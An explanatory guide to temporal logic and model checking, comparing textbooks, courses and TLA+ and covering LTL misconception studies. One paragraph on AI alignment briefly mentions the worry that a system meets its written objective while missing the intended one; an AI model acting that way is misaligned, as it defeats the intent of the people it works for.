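# Learning temporal logic and model checking: textbooks, courses and tools

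## What temporal logic and model checking are

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for stating how a system may behave over time. Model checking is an automatic method for finding out whether a model of a system obeys such a statement. Engineers use the two together on long-running systems that keep reacting to their surroundings, such as communication protocols, computer chips, lift controllers and spacecraft software. In *Model Checking*, Clarke recalls proposing the method in the early 1980s with his students E. A. Emerson and A. P. Sistla. Joseph Sifakis and J. P. Queille independently developed a similar method in Grenoble at about the same time.

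Model checking catches errors that are easy to miss when reading a program. *Principles of Model Checking* (Baier and Katoen, 2008) gives an example with three small programs that run side by side and share a number x. One adds 1 whenever x is below 200, another subtracts 1 whenever x is above 0, and the third resets x to 0 when it reaches 200. x can reach −1, even though it looks as though it must stay between 0 and 200. Suppose x is 200. The subtracting program checks that x is above 0, but before it subtracts, the resetting program sets x to 0. The subtraction then leaves x at −1. A tester would need luck to hit that order of steps, whereas a model checker goes through every possible order.

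### A model with three states

Take a system that answers requests, one at a time. It has three states: idle, with nothing to do; asked, with a request waiting; and answered, with a reply just sent. It starts in idle and has four possible moves:

```
idle      →  asked
asked     →  asked
asked     →  answered
answered  →  idle
```

This is already a transition system, the basic kind of model in the subject. It has states, moves between them, one or more starting states, and a label on each state, which is the set of basic facts that hold there. Here the basic facts are idle, asked and answered, and each state is labelled with its own name. In a model of a real program, a state would stand for the values of all the variables and the place the program has reached, and the labels would include only the facts of interest, such as "x is below 200". In symbols, a transition system is a tuple (S,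 →, I, AP, L), where S is the set of states, → the set of moves, I the set of starting states, AP the set of basic facts, and L the function that gives each state its label, a subset of AP. Baier and Katoen also attach names to the moves, which this definition omits.

The state *asked* has two outgoing transitions, and the model does not specify which one the system takes or give either a probability. The modeller uses the loop from *asked* to itself to leave the delay open, so the answer may take one step or a thousand.

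A run of the model is an infinite path along the arrows starting from idle, and its trace is the sequence of labels on that path. One trace repeats idle, asked, answered forever. Another starts with idle and then repeats asked forever. Textbooks usually take all runs to be infinite because it keeps the mathematics simple. For a system that can stop, Baier and Katoen add a state that loops to itself, so that the trace is still infinite.

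A specification states precisely what a system must or must not do. Mathematically, it amounts to a set P of acceptable infinite traces, and a transition system TS satisfies it when Traces(TS) ⊆ P, meaning every trace of the system is in P. A temporal logic describes such sets with short formulas. For example, the linear temporal logic (LTL) formula G(asked → F answered), where G means "always" and F means "eventually", describes the set of traces on which every request eventually gets an answer.

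A model checker is a program that decides whether a given model satisfies a given specification. If the model does not, the checker usually returns a counterexample, a run of the model that violates the specification. Engineers value this output most because they can replay the run step by step and see where it went wrong.

### Safety and liveness

The small system might have two requirements. It must never go straight from idle to answered, because that would answer a request nobody made, and it must eventually answer every request.

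The model satisfies the requirement against unrequested answers, because only the asked state leads to answered. If a modeller added an arrow from idle to answered, the model checker would return the run that goes from idle to answered. Those two states are enough to prove the violation, because nothing the system does afterwards can undo it.

The model fails the requirement that every request gets an answer. The counterexample is the infinite run idle, asked, asked, asked, and so on, which a model checker can print in finite form as a lead-in (idle) followed by a loop (asked). No finite part of this run violates the requirement, because even after a million steps in asked, an answer could still come at the next step.

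Leslie Lamport described these two kinds of requirement in 1977. A safety property requires that nothing bad happens, and a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition to match the one for safety. Write u for a finite trace and ρ for an infinite continuation of it:

- P is a safety property if every infinite trace outside P has a finite beginning u such that uρ is outside P for every ρ.
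- P is a liveness property if for every finite u there is some ρ such that uρ is in P.

Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, calls the fatal beginning u a bad prefix. Safety properties have bad prefixes and liveness properties have none, so a finite run can refute a safety property but never a liveness property. The English wording is a poor guide to whether a property is safety or liveness. "Every request gets an answer within three steps" sounds like the earlier requirement with a detail added, but it is a safety property, and the run "idle, asked, asked, asked, asked" refutes it.

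Many requirements combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. In the small system, consider the requirement that, starting from a request, the system stays in *asked* until it reaches *answered*. Let P be the set of traces that meet this requirement, where each step is *idle*, *asked* or *answered*. The bad prefixes are those in which *idle* appears before *answered*. The smallest safety property containing P excludes only the traces with a bad prefix. It therefore contains exactly one trace outside P, the one that stays in *asked* forever, because every finite prefix of that trace can still be extended to a trace in P. The liveness property contains every trace except that one, and the intersection of the two properties is P. The split is useful in proofs because the two parts need different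 arguments. A safety proof shows that every step preserves some condition, and a liveness proof shows that some quantity keeps decreasing and cannot do so forever.

Specifying only safety requirements is a mistake because, as Baier and Katoen point out, a system can meet them by doing nothing. For example, a system that never leaves its idle state gives no unrequested answers. Liveness requirements are meant to force some progress.

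Whether the endless wait in the state *asked* is a real fault depends on what the loop stands for. If it stands for a worker process that can hang, the model checker has found a fault. If it only means "still working", the endless run appears only because the model leaves the delay open, and the modeller can add a fairness assumption to exclude it. One common form discards every run in which, from some point on, a move is always possible but the system never takes it. Under that assumption, the model satisfies the requirement. The assumption is a claim about the real system, so the verdict depends on that claim being true.

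### The search, and state explosion

Merz's *An introduction to model checking* describes a procedure, simple enough to do by hand, for checking requirements that a single state can violate. The model checker keeps a list of states still to examine and a record of states already seen. It takes a state off the list, tests it, and adds to the list any successors not yet in the record. It repeats this until a state fails the test or the list runs out.

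Suppose the claim to be checked is that the system is never in answered, which is false. The search tests idle, which passes, and adds asked, which also passes. The loop on asked adds nothing new, but its other move adds answered, which fails. The counterexample is idle, asked, answered, which is useful because it shows that the model can produce an answer. Liveness takes more work to check, because the model checker has to look for a loop on which the good thing never happens.

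The search has to visit every state the system can reach. Each yes/no variable can double the number of states, so n variables give up to 2ⁿ. Ten variables give up to 1,024 states, and thirty give up to 1,073,741,824. Thirty variables can therefore exceed the limit of about 10⁸ to 10⁹ states that Baier and Katoen gave in 2008 for tools that store states one by one. Components running side by side also multiply the number of states. Ten independent copies of the three-state system have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, and twenty copies have about 3.5 billion. This growth is called the state explosion problem, and Clarke describes his career as a 27-year quest to overcome it.

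Merz measured the effect on a toy lift controller with SPIN, a widely used model checker. Checking basic safety conditions required 6,151 states for a building with four floors, 35,721 for five and 194,556 for six. Checking that the lift eventually serves every call from one particular floor took 1.1, 9.6 and 76.6 seconds respectively.

To cope with large state spaces, some tools represent sets of states compactly instead of listing them, and some skip orders of events that make no difference. Modellers also often merge states whose differences do not matter for the question at hand. For some problems with a helpful structure, Baier and Katoen report handling state spaces of 10²⁰ and even 10⁴⁷⁶ states. Merging states can introduce runs that the original model lacks, so a counterexample may be spurious. Merz recommends using such a counterexample to improve the simplified model.

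### Verification and validation

Verification, the part that a machine can do, means checking that a model satisfies a specification. Validation means checking that the specification captures what its author meant. Baier and Katoen summarize validation as "check that we are verifying the right thing", and they note that both the model and the formula may be wrong.

A formula can be much weaker than the requirement it is meant to express. For example, G(asked → F answered) holds in a system that takes a hundred years over each reply. It also holds in a system whose replies are all false, because the label answered does not record what the answer was, and in a system that never leaves idle, because no requests are made. A model checker will report success in all of these cases, so a person has to notice that the formula is too weak.

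A failed check also needs careful interpretation. The design may be faulty, the model may misrepresent the design, or the formula may misstate the requirement, and the counterexample looks alike in each case. After correcting a formula, one reruns only that check, but after correcting the model, one has to repeat all the earlier checks because they used the faulty model. Problems often come to light before any tool runs. Baier and Katoen cite work on part of the ISDN telephone protocol in which writing the requirements formally exposed 55% of them as inconsistent.

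### Five skills

Learning temporal logic and model checking involves several skills, and having one does not guarantee having the others. Readers can judge a book, course or tool by which of these skills it trains.

- Reading a formula: given G(asked → F answered) and a trace, deciding whether the trace satisfies it.
- Writing a formula: turning a wish such as "it should always answer" into logic, which includes noticing that the English leaves the deadline open.
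- Building a model: deciding that three states are enough, and that asked needs a loop. Baier and Katoen call the choice of the right level of abstraction "really an art".
- Running a tool and interpreting its answer: getting the endless wait in asked as output and working out whether to blame the design, the model, the formula or a missing fairness assumption.
- Proving or extending the theory: proving the split into safety and liveness, say, or devising a checking method for a new logic. Many people who use model checkers at work never need this one.

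AI alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, are interested in temporal logic partly because it can state exactly the order in which events must happen. Many rules that people want an AI agent to follow are of this kind, such as never running a piece of code before a person has approved it. Tests only sample an agent's behaviour, whereas a model checker covers every run of its model, and proposals for AI with formal guarantees aim for similar assurance about AI systems. Alignment researchers are also familiar with the gap between verification and validation, since a system that meets its written objective but misses the intended one is among their central worries. However, model checking needs a transition system of manageable size, and nobody has one for a large neural network, let alone for the world in which it acts.

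## The standard textbooks compared

Three textbooks take a reader from transition systems to the algorithms inside a model checker. *Principles of Model Checking*, by Baier and Katoen (2008), has 975 pages and opens with how to model a system. *Logic in Computer Science*, by Huth and Ryan (2004), opens with the logic of "and", "or" and "not" and reaches model checking on page 172. The second edition of *Model Checking* (2018), by Clarke, Orna Grumberg, Daniel Kroening, Doron Peled and Helmut Veith, has 424 pages and presents its first checking algorithm on page 53. Each costs between $73 and $80 new, so price hardly matters in choosing between them.

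### Scope, prerequisites and exercises

The first six chapters of Baier and Katoen (448 pages) cover modelling, safety and liveness, automata, linear temporal logic and computation tree logic (CTL), whose formulas describe the possible futures that branch from a state. Two long chapters then cover ways to limit state explosion, followed by one on systems with clocks. The last and longest chapter, at 164 pages, covers probabilistic systems. Neither Huth and Ryan nor Clarke has a chapter on probability, so a reader who plans to study probabilistic models will probably want Baier and Katoen's 2008 book eventually.

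The book is written like a mathematics textbook, with numbered definitions, theorems and examples, but the examples explain a lot. For instance, it gives the grammar of CTL and then a list of formulas that break it, such as ∃(x = 1 ∧ ∀○(x ≥ 3)). This formula is invalid because ∃ means "on some path" and has to stand in front of a statement about a path, while the part in brackets is a statement about a single state. The pages are clear enough that Farzan taught CTL at the University of Toronto from slides made up largely of pages copied from the book (*Computational Tree Logic (CTL)*, 2020).

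Baier and Katoen's textbook has modest formal prerequisites. A 22-page appendix reviews formal languages, propositional logic, graphs and computational complexity, though it is probably too quick for someone new to all of them. The book has about ninety pages of practical and theoretical exercises but no solutions.

Huth and Ryan assume only elementary arithmetic and basic set notation. They also explain which chapters depend on which, so someone who only wants model checking can read the first 44 pages, on propositional logic, and skip to chapter 3, *Verification by model checking* (pages 172–255), which is fewer than 130 pages in all. The rest of the book covers predicate logic, proofs about programs, logics of knowledge, and binary decision diagrams, which store sets of states compactly.

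Chapter 3 also gives readers practice with NuSMV, a free model checker, on three main examples. One is the old puzzle of a ferryman who must take a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, one at a time, without leaving the goat alone with either of the others. Readers claim that no safe crossing exists, and the counterexample NuSMV finds is a solution to the puzzle. Another example is mutual exclusion, the problem of keeping two processes from using the same resource at once. The first model of it fails, and the authors then repair it. Buday (2008), in *Book review*, calls this failed attempt a gem, since in practice nobody gets such a model right the first time.

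Reviewers like the book for beginners but disagree a little about its looseness. Buday finds it thorough and clear, and warns only that readers need some mathematical maturity. In *Book review*, van Raamsdonk (2001) called the first edition "more textual than mathematical" and thought this a good policy for computer scientists that the authors sometimes took too far. In places she had to read the text twice to find where a definition began and ended. Baier and Katoen always make this clear, which is one reason to keep their book at hand even when learning from the other.

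Buday complains mainly that many of the book's exercises have no solutions or hints, which hinders anyone studying alone. Huth and Ryan release solutions to the starred exercises only to instructors, but they offer readers a web tutor with multiple-choice questions. When van Raamsdonk tried it in 2001, it had just over fifty questions, all with answers and many with explanations.

In his foreword to the first edition of Huth and Ryan, Clarke says that until then he had not known of any text that tried to explain how model checking works to undergraduates and beginning graduate students. His own textbook had appeared in 1999, so he seems not to have counted it as one. Its contents fit that view, since it has 16 pages on temporal logic before it turns to algorithms, and most of the second edition's twenty chapters cover one algorithmic idea each. It suits readers who want to know why a tool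 is fast or who plan to build one.

### The same algorithm in two books

The difference between the two more introductory books is clearest in their explanations of how to decide whether a model satisfies a CTL formula. Both explain how to find the set of states where each part of the formula holds, starting with the smallest parts.

| | Huth and Ryan | Baier and Katoen |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm starts on page | 222 | 341 |
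| Basic algorithm | 8 pages | 17 pages, with proofs and running costs |
| Correctness proofs | 7 further pages | included above |
| Fairness assumptions | 2 pages | 15 pages |
| Counterexamples | no section of their own | 8 pages |
| Version using binary decision diagrams | 32 pages, in a later chapter | 41 pages |
| Exercises for the chapter | 9 pages, LTL and CTL together | 16 pages, mostly CTL |

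Huth and Ryan write the algorithm as short pieces of pseudo-code that each return a set of states. They prove the pieces correct only at the end of the chapter, using a general fact about functions from sets of states to sets of states. If such a function never returns a smaller set when its input grows, then applying it repeatedly, starting from the empty set, gives sets that can only grow. With n states, the sets stop changing after at most n rounds, at the smallest set that the function leaves unchanged. Starting from the set of all states gives the largest such set in the same way. The loop for "p until q, on some path" grows its set from below, and the loop for "p forever, on some path" shrinks its set from above.

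Buday finds it inelegant to prove the fact only for finite sets, because the general proof is not much longer. The restriction does learners little harm, since the models in the chapter are finite.

Baier and Katoen skip the general fact and characterise the sets directly. For example, the states where "p until q" holds on some path form the smallest set that contains every q-state and every p-state with a move into the set. They then turn each characterisation into a search over the graph of states and show that the running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula. A reader who follows this could adapt the method to a new logic, which is the fifth of the skills a learner may want. A reader of Huth and Ryan reaches that point sooner, and has already run a model checker on several models by page 222.

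Another point in favour of the general fact is that the seven pages of proof in Huth and Ryan describe fairly closely what NuSMV does. In *CTL and LTL Model Checking Algorithms*, Melatti (2025) tells students at the University of L'Aquila that the textbook graph search assumes that all states and moves fit into memory, and that the version used in practice grows or shrinks sets until they stop changing. Baier and Katoen present this set-based version forty pages after the basic one.

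Even Katoen does not teach all of his treatment. His lecture *CTL Model Checking* (Katoen, 2019), given at RWTH Aachen University in the winter term of 2019–20, covers the basic algorithm and its complexity in 44 slides and leaves out counterexamples for CTL as beyond the scope of the course.

### What the 2008 book leaves out

Penguin Random House still lists the 2008 hardcover of Baier and Katoen at $80, and there is no sign of a second edition. The book's age explains some of its gaps, but its largest omission, the use of SAT solvers, was a choice, because Armin Biere and colleagues had introduced SAT-based bounded model checking in 1999. A SAT solver is a program that looks for values of true/false variables that make a given formula true. In bounded model checking, the tool writes "there is a bad run of at most k steps" as such a formula and passes it to the solver. Any values the solver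 finds give a counterexample.

Other developments came too late to be included. Aaron Bradley published the idea behind property-directed reachability, a strong SAT-based method for proving safety properties, in 2011. Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi gave LTL over finite traces (LTLf) its standard modern treatment in 2013. Katoen's group in Aachen released Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems, in 2017.

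The second edition of Clarke is the book to read for SAT-based methods, which the first edition of 1999 doesn't cover. It has one chapter on how SAT solvers work and another on five ways of checking models with them, including bounded model checking and property-directed reachability. It also has new chapters on checking software and on learning automata from a system's behaviour. Readers who only want to understand and use temporal logic lose little by staying with the 2008 book, because the definitions of transition systems, LTL, CTL and Büchi automata have not changed.

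### Shorter, freer and more specialised books

Merz has written a free, chapter-length introduction that is worth reading before buying a textbook. For more depth, he recommends the books by Clarke and by Huth and Ryan, as well as *Systems and Software Verification* (2001), a small book by Bérard, Bidoit and colleagues that lecture courses mention less often. Its first part presents the theory in simple terms, its second explains how to write temporal logic specifications in practice, and its third surveys the main tools of the time. The survey is badly out of date, but the book is worth looking up for its part on writing specifications, which the larger textbooks cover only briefly. Huth and Ryan give about a page each to common LTL and CTL patterns, and Baier and Katoen give eight pages to specifying properties in LTL.

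The *Handbook of Model Checking* (2018) is a reference work of 32 chapters and more than 1,200 pages, edited by Clarke, Thomas Henzinger, Helmut Veith and Roderick Bloem. A researcher who needs the state of knowledge on one technique, as of about 2018, can read only the chapter on it.

Unlike any of the big three, *Automata Theory* (Esparza and Blondin, 2023) is open access and includes solutions to about two thirds of its exercises, which helps people studying alone. It treats automata as data structures for storing and combining sets inside a program. It starts with automata on finite words, uses them for text search and for checking programs, then moves on to infinite words and finally to model checking for temporal logic. The publisher claims it is the first introduction to automata on infinite words that doesn't require prior knowledge of finite automata. Esparza's slides from his master's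 course in Munich are also free. The book has no chapter on CTL or on modelling systems, so it complements a general textbook rather than replacing one.

*Temporal Logics in Computer Science* (2016), by Stéphane Demri, Valentin Goranko and Martin Lange, is about the logics themselves, including what each logic can express, how hard each is to decide, and how to build decision procedures from tableaux, automata and games. It also covers logics for reasoning about what groups of agents can bring about, which none of the three main textbooks covers. For most readers, it is a second or third book on the subject.

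### TLA+, a route through design

Leslie Lamport, who introduced the terms safety and liveness, came to the subject from the design of distributed systems. In his specification language TLA+ the model and the requirement are both formulas, and an engineer writes them before any code exists. The three-state system that answers requests looks like this:

```
VARIABLE state

Init == state = "idle"

Next == \/ state = "idle"     /\ state' = "asked"
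        \/ state = "asked"    /\ state' \in {"asked", "answered"}
        \/ state = "answered" /\ state' = "idle"

Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_state
```

A variable with a prime stands for its value after one step, `/\` means "and", and `\/` means "or". Init describes the starting state and Next lists the permitted moves. Spec combines them, so the system starts as Init requires and each step either follows Next or leaves state unchanged. The brackets around Next and their subscript allow the steps that leave state unchanged.

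Lamport calls a step that changes nothing a stuttering step, and he allows such steps everywhere. A more detailed model of the same system may take five steps where this one takes one, and four of the five leave the variable state unchanged. Because Spec permits these steps, an engineer can check the detailed design against the coarse one directly, by showing that one formula implies the other.

Because Spec lets the system stay in any state, the small model no longer needs the loop on "asked". Spec also lets the system stop for good in any state, so the requirement that every request gets an answer fails until the modeller adds a fairness assumption, written here in TLA+ as WF_state(Next). Learners using TLA+ therefore encounter fairness with the first liveness property they try, while readers of Baier and Katoen reach it about 125 pages in.

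Lamport's TLA+ book, *Specifying Systems* (2002), and his video course are free on his website. The course goes from a water-jug puzzle to protocols by which several databases agree to commit a transaction. TLC, a model checker for TLA+, checks finite instances of a specification by listing their states. Hillel Wayne's *Practical TLA+* (2018) starts from PlusCal, a notation closer to ordinary programming that a tool translates into TLA+. This route leaves out most of the theory, so someone can become good at TLA+ without seeing CTL, a Büchi automaton or the inside of a model checker.

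### Which skills each book trains

The ratings below are judgements based on the pages, exercises and tool material that each work devotes to a skill. They have not been checked by testing readers.

| | Reading a formula | Writing a formula | Building a model | Running a tool | Proving the theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baier and Katoen | much | some | much | little | much |
| Huth and Ryan | much | some | some | much | some |
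| Clarke | some | little | some | little | much |
| Handbook of Model Checking | little | little | little | little | much |
| Bérard and colleagues | some | much | some | some, with old tools | little |
| Esparza and Blondin | some | little | little | none | much |
| Demri, Goranko and Lange | much | little | none | none | much |
| Lamport's TLA+ material | some | much | much | much | little |

Baier and Katoen's book scores high on modelling because a 70-page chapter covers building system models from parts, using shared variables, message channels and a cut-down version of Promela, the input language of the model checker SPIN. It scores low on tools because it has no chapter on running a model checker. SPIN's documentation or chapter 3 of Huth and Ryan fills most of that gap.

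### Courses built on the books

Teachers praise the 2008 book mostly for its completeness. François Laroussinie, who co-wrote the textbook by Bérard and colleagues, reviewed the 2008 book for *The Computer Journal* and saw it as a kind of reference manual from which lecturers can select parts. In *Advanced model checking*, Katoen quotes Gerard Holzmann, who wrote SPIN, praising the book's "crystal clear prose". Both remarks come from pages that promote the book, so the lack of criticism is unsurprising, but Laroussinie's description fits the way courses use it.

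At Aachen, Katoen has split the book between courses. His introductory course included the basic CTL algorithm. His advanced course in 2014 covered binary decision diagrams, abstraction, partial-order reduction and clocks, and required an earlier course on formal languages and automata. He teaches the chapter on probability separately. Farzan drew on the chapters on linear and branching time for a general course in Toronto. *Introduction to Model Checking*, Grabmayer and Tuosto's preview of a 2024–25 course, presents Deep Space 1, a NASA probe, and the five concurrency errors that model checking found in its software. It then presents Baier and Katoen's example of three programs that share a variable x.

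Other teachers use the original paper or write their own material. In spring 2026 Elsa Gunter taught CTL checking at the University of Illinois from the paper in which Clarke, Emerson and Sistla set out the algorithm, though only in outline. Melatti gives the textbook algorithm and then explains how SPIN and NuSMV check models in practice, which is useful for students who wonder why the two tools behave so differently. Both courses suggest that a lecturer can teach the algorithm well without the standard textbooks.

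A learner who isn't at a university can follow a similar path. NPTEL, India's free programme of online university courses, ran a model-checking course by B. Srivathsan in the second half of 2015. The course covers CTL in three short modules. The first shows how to rewrite every formula using three basic operators, the second gives a labelling procedure for each operator, and NPTEL's *Final algorithm* (2015) combines them and works through one nested formula on a model with eight states. Madhukar (2023), in *CTL Model Checking and BDDs*, reused these examples for a course at IIT Delhi and covered the algorithm and binary decision diagrams in two lectures. That pace is realistic for following the algorithm on a small graph, but the exercises in either textbook take much longer.

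## Linear temporal logic and the mistakes people make with it

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has so few operators that its definition fits on half a page, but people still make mistakes with it, including researchers who use it in their work. They tend to make the same few mistakes, most of which come from details of the definition that are easy to miss.

### The definition

An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite trace. The smallest formulas are basic facts, such as *red* for "the red light is on". The following grammar generates the rest, with p standing for any basic fact:

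```
φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ
```

X means "next" and U means "until". The connectives ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") are shorthand built from ¬ ("not") and ∧ ("and"). F φ ("eventually φ") abbreviates true U φ, and G φ ("always φ") abbreviates ¬F ¬φ. The same grammar works for finite traces, as in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), because only the meaning of the operators changes.

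That meaning is defined over a trace σ = s₀ s₁ s₂ …, where each state sᵢ is the set of facts that hold at moment i. σ>>k is what remains of the trace after dropping the first k states, and ⊨ means "satisfies".

```
σ ⊨ p        if p is in s₀
σ ⊨ ¬φ       if σ does not satisfy φ
σ ⊨ φ ∧ ψ    if σ satisfies both φ and ψ
σ ⊨ X φ      if σ>>1 ⊨ φ
σ ⊨ F φ      if σ>>k ⊨ φ for some k ≥ 0
σ ⊨ G φ      if σ>>k ⊨ φ for every k ≥ 0
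σ ⊨ φ U ψ    if σ>>k ⊨ ψ for some k ≥ 0, and σ>>j ⊨ φ for every j < k
```

A formula with no temporal operator concerns only the first state, so *red* is true of every trace that starts with the red light on, whatever comes later. "Eventually" and "always" both include the present, because k can be 0. The English word "until" leaves open whether ψ must happen and whether φ can still hold afterwards. The formula φ U ψ requires ψ to hold at some point and φ to hold at every position before then, but φ may be true or false from then on. If ψ holds at the first position, φ need not hold at all.

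The table below works through a trace with two lights, in which the last state repeats forever.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4, repeating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lights on | red | red | blue | none | red |
| X red | true | false | false | true | true |
| F blue | true | true | true | false | false |
| G red | false | false | false | false | true |
| red U blue | true | true | true | false | false |

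A formula is true of the whole trace if its entry at position 0 is true, so red U blue holds here and G red does not. You can fill in the U row from right to left, because φ U ψ holds at a position exactly when either ψ holds there, or φ holds there and φ U ψ holds at the next position.

The order of nested operators matters. GF red means that the red light is on infinitely often. FG red means that from some point on it stays on forever. A light that blinks on and off forever satisfies GF red but violates FG red.

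One mistake is to conclude from a failed check of a formula that its negation holds. Each trace satisfies either a formula or its negation, but a transition system satisfies a formula only if all its traces do, so it can fail both. The three-state system that answers requests fails F answered because it may wait forever in *asked*, and it fails ¬F answered because it may also reply.

### The light that turns on exactly once

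The slides for a talk by Prasad, Nelson and colleagues, *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, contain a good test of whether someone has absorbed these clauses. The task is to write "the blue light turns on exactly once" in LTL. Many people write this:

```
F(blue ∧ X G ¬blue)
```

The formula means that the light is on at least once and only finitely often. It is easily misread as "exactly once" because, read aloud, it becomes "at some point the light is on, and from the next state onwards it is never on again". On a trace where the light is on, off, on, and then off forever, the formula is true even though the light is on twice. The clause for F needs some k at which the part in brackets holds, and k = 2 works because the light is on there and never on afterwards. In general, k can be the last state in which the light is on, because the formula doesn't restrict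 the states before k.

The correct formula replaces F with an until:

```
¬blue U (blue ∧ X G ¬blue)
```

The part in brackets still picks out the last blue state, but the clause for U now requires the light to be off at every position before it. On the trace above, k has to be 2, and the formula fails because the light is on at position 0. If the only blue state is the first state, the formula holds because there are no earlier positions to check. Some people find the equivalent formula F blue ∧ G(blue → X G ¬blue) easier to read. It means that the light is on at least once, and whenever it is on, it is off at every later position.

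In both correct versions, "turns on exactly once" means "is on in exactly one state". In ordinary English, a light that comes on, stays on for three states and then goes off for good has also turned on exactly once, but both formulas are false for it. The author has to choose between these meanings before writing any logic.

### Traces that end

Many runs end, for example when a program terminates or a robot completes its task. LTLf interprets LTL over finite traces s₀ … s_N. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, sets the two definitions side by side. The only difference is that in LTLf every position a clause mentions must exist. F φ therefore requires φ to hold by the last state, and G φ requires φ only in the remaining states.

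In LTL over finite traces (LTLf), X φ requires a next state, so it is false in the last state whatever φ is. LTLf therefore has a second operator, weak next (XW), which is true in the last state and otherwise works like X. ¬X a and X ¬a are equivalent in LTL, but in the last state of a finite trace the first is true and the second is false.

GF a and FG a mean different things in LTL, but in LTLf, which interprets formulas over finite traces, both mean that a holds in the last state. If a finite trace satisfies GF a, then for every position, a holds there or at some later position. No position comes after the last one, so a must hold in the last state. Conversely, if a holds in the last state, then every position has a position at or after it where a holds, so GF a is true.

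If the trace satisfies FG a, then a holds at every position from some k up to N, including N. Conversely, if a holds in the last state, then FG a holds with k = N, because that is the only position to check.

The argument works only if the trace has a last state, but some definitions, including the one in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, also allow the empty trace. By the clauses above, the empty trace satisfies GF a, because it has no position where F a could fail, and violates FG a.

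So LTLf has no way to express "infinitely often", or any fairness assumption that depends on it. In exchange, it makes deadlines easy when the end of the trace is the deadline. Greenman and colleagues imagine a philosopher who, if she wants her ice cream, must eat it before it melts. If the trace ends when the ice cream melts, G(wants → F eats) is enough. In LTL the trace goes on forever, so the author has to add a fact *melted* and write this:

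```
¬melted ∧ F melted ∧ G(melted → G melted)
        ∧ G(melted ∨ (wants → F(eats ∧ ¬melted)))
```

An LTL formula can stop working when it is copied into LTLf, where traces are finite. In LTL, G(red → X(¬red ∧ X red)) describes a light that blinks once it has come on. No finite trace with a red state satisfies it, because each red state requires another two steps later. When Greenman and colleagues asked people to describe this formula in LTLf, seven answers missed the problem, including one that concluded the trace must have at least three states. Replacing each X with XW fixes the formula.

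The reverse mistake also occurs. FG green is a correct LTLf formula for "green is on in the final state". An infinite trace has no final state, so the right answer for LTL is that the requirement makes no sense, but six answers used FG green for LTL too.

### How often people get it wrong

*Little Tricky Logic*, published in October 2022 by Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, is to their knowledge the first in-depth study of misconceptions about LTL. They began it after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a research talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of LTL, noticed the mistake.

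They tested three tasks: putting a formula into English, writing a formula for an English sentence, and judging whether a trace satisfies a formula. In the first of four rounds, 90 students in a logic course at a US university wrote questions on the first two tasks for one another and answered them, to uncover difficulties that an expert might not think to test. The researchers kept the questions that drew the most revealing mistakes, added the judging task, and gave the new set to 57 students the following year.

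They then sent shorter sets of questions to 29 researchers, all with some exposure to LTL and 22 of them working in formal methods. Finally, they interviewed 11 more students, who reasoned aloud as they answered. Hearing someone's reasons helps to tell a slip from a misconception, which is a stable wrong idea. For the written formulas, two authors sorted wrong answers by type. On a final test, their labels had a Cohen's kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement.

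The 2024 study by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues added more than 3,000 answers from five surveys, three on LTLf and two on LTL with students of embedded systems. The table gives the share of wrong answers in both studies.

| Group | Judging | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students, 2021 | at least 12% | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | at least 3% | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, interviewed, 2022 | at least 14% | 24% | 47% |
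| 22 students of LTLf, 2023 | 2% | 16% | 21% |
| 18 students of LTLf, 2024 | 3% | 16% | 25% |
| 24 researchers, LTLf symposium, 2023 | 8% | 20% | 34% |
| 31 embedded-systems students before a lecture on LTL, 2022 | 27% | 48% | 66% |
| 24 students from the same course after it, 2022 | 20% | 39% | 63% |

The "at least" figures count only the wrong judgements that Greenman and colleagues could match to a misconception (64 of 513, 4 of 116 and 14 of 99). The surveys used different questions, so it is safer to compare figures within a row of the table than within a column.

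Writing formulas was the hardest task in every group, which is unfortunate because anyone who uses the logic has to do it. Part of the gap may come from the marking. Someone who translates red U green as "red is on until green is on" has only repeated the formula in English, so a marker can't tell whether they know what U means. But a marker can check whether a written formula is equivalent to the right one.

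The researchers in 2021 did better than the students but still got more than a quarter of their formulas wrong. In 2023 the symposium attendees did worse than the students. This is only weak evidence that expertise doesn't help, because the attendees started the survey in a 15-minute conference slot with no explanation of LTLf beforehand, and only 11 of them claimed to know LTLf in particular. The students had just had a lecture on it.

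Three of the four rounds in the first study drew on the same course with the same instructor. Nobody in either study was using a model checker on a real problem, where a surprising counterexample might have exposed a bad formula. On the other hand, the systems were three lights or a toy locomotive, and a realistic specification gives people more chances to go wrong. A correct answer can also hide a misconception. Someone who writes (x U y) ∧ F y has the right formula, but the unnecessary F y suggests they think U does not guarantee y.

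Judging traces was the easiest task in every group, and the tool PICK, described in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, uses this. It generates several candidate formulas for an English sentence and shows the user traces on which the candidates differ. The user accepts or rejects each trace, and PICK drops the candidates that disagree with the user's answer. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial on people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, using answers from the earlier surveys as candidates. The median participant classified between 8 and 13 traces per problem.

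### The main misconceptions

The commonest mistake in writing formulas is to leave out a G, which the researchers call *implicit G*. It topped the list of writing errors in all three groups of the first study, and every writing question drew at least one answer with a G missing. Suppose the requirement is that whenever the engine is on, the headlight is on then or later. The formula is G(engine → F headlight), and the common error is

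```
engine → F headlight
```

The requirement fails on a trace where everything is off in the first state, and afterwards the engine is always on and the headlight always off. The short formula is still true, because it concerns only the first state, where the engine is off. A model checker given the short formula would therefore pass any system that starts with its engine off, whatever it does later.

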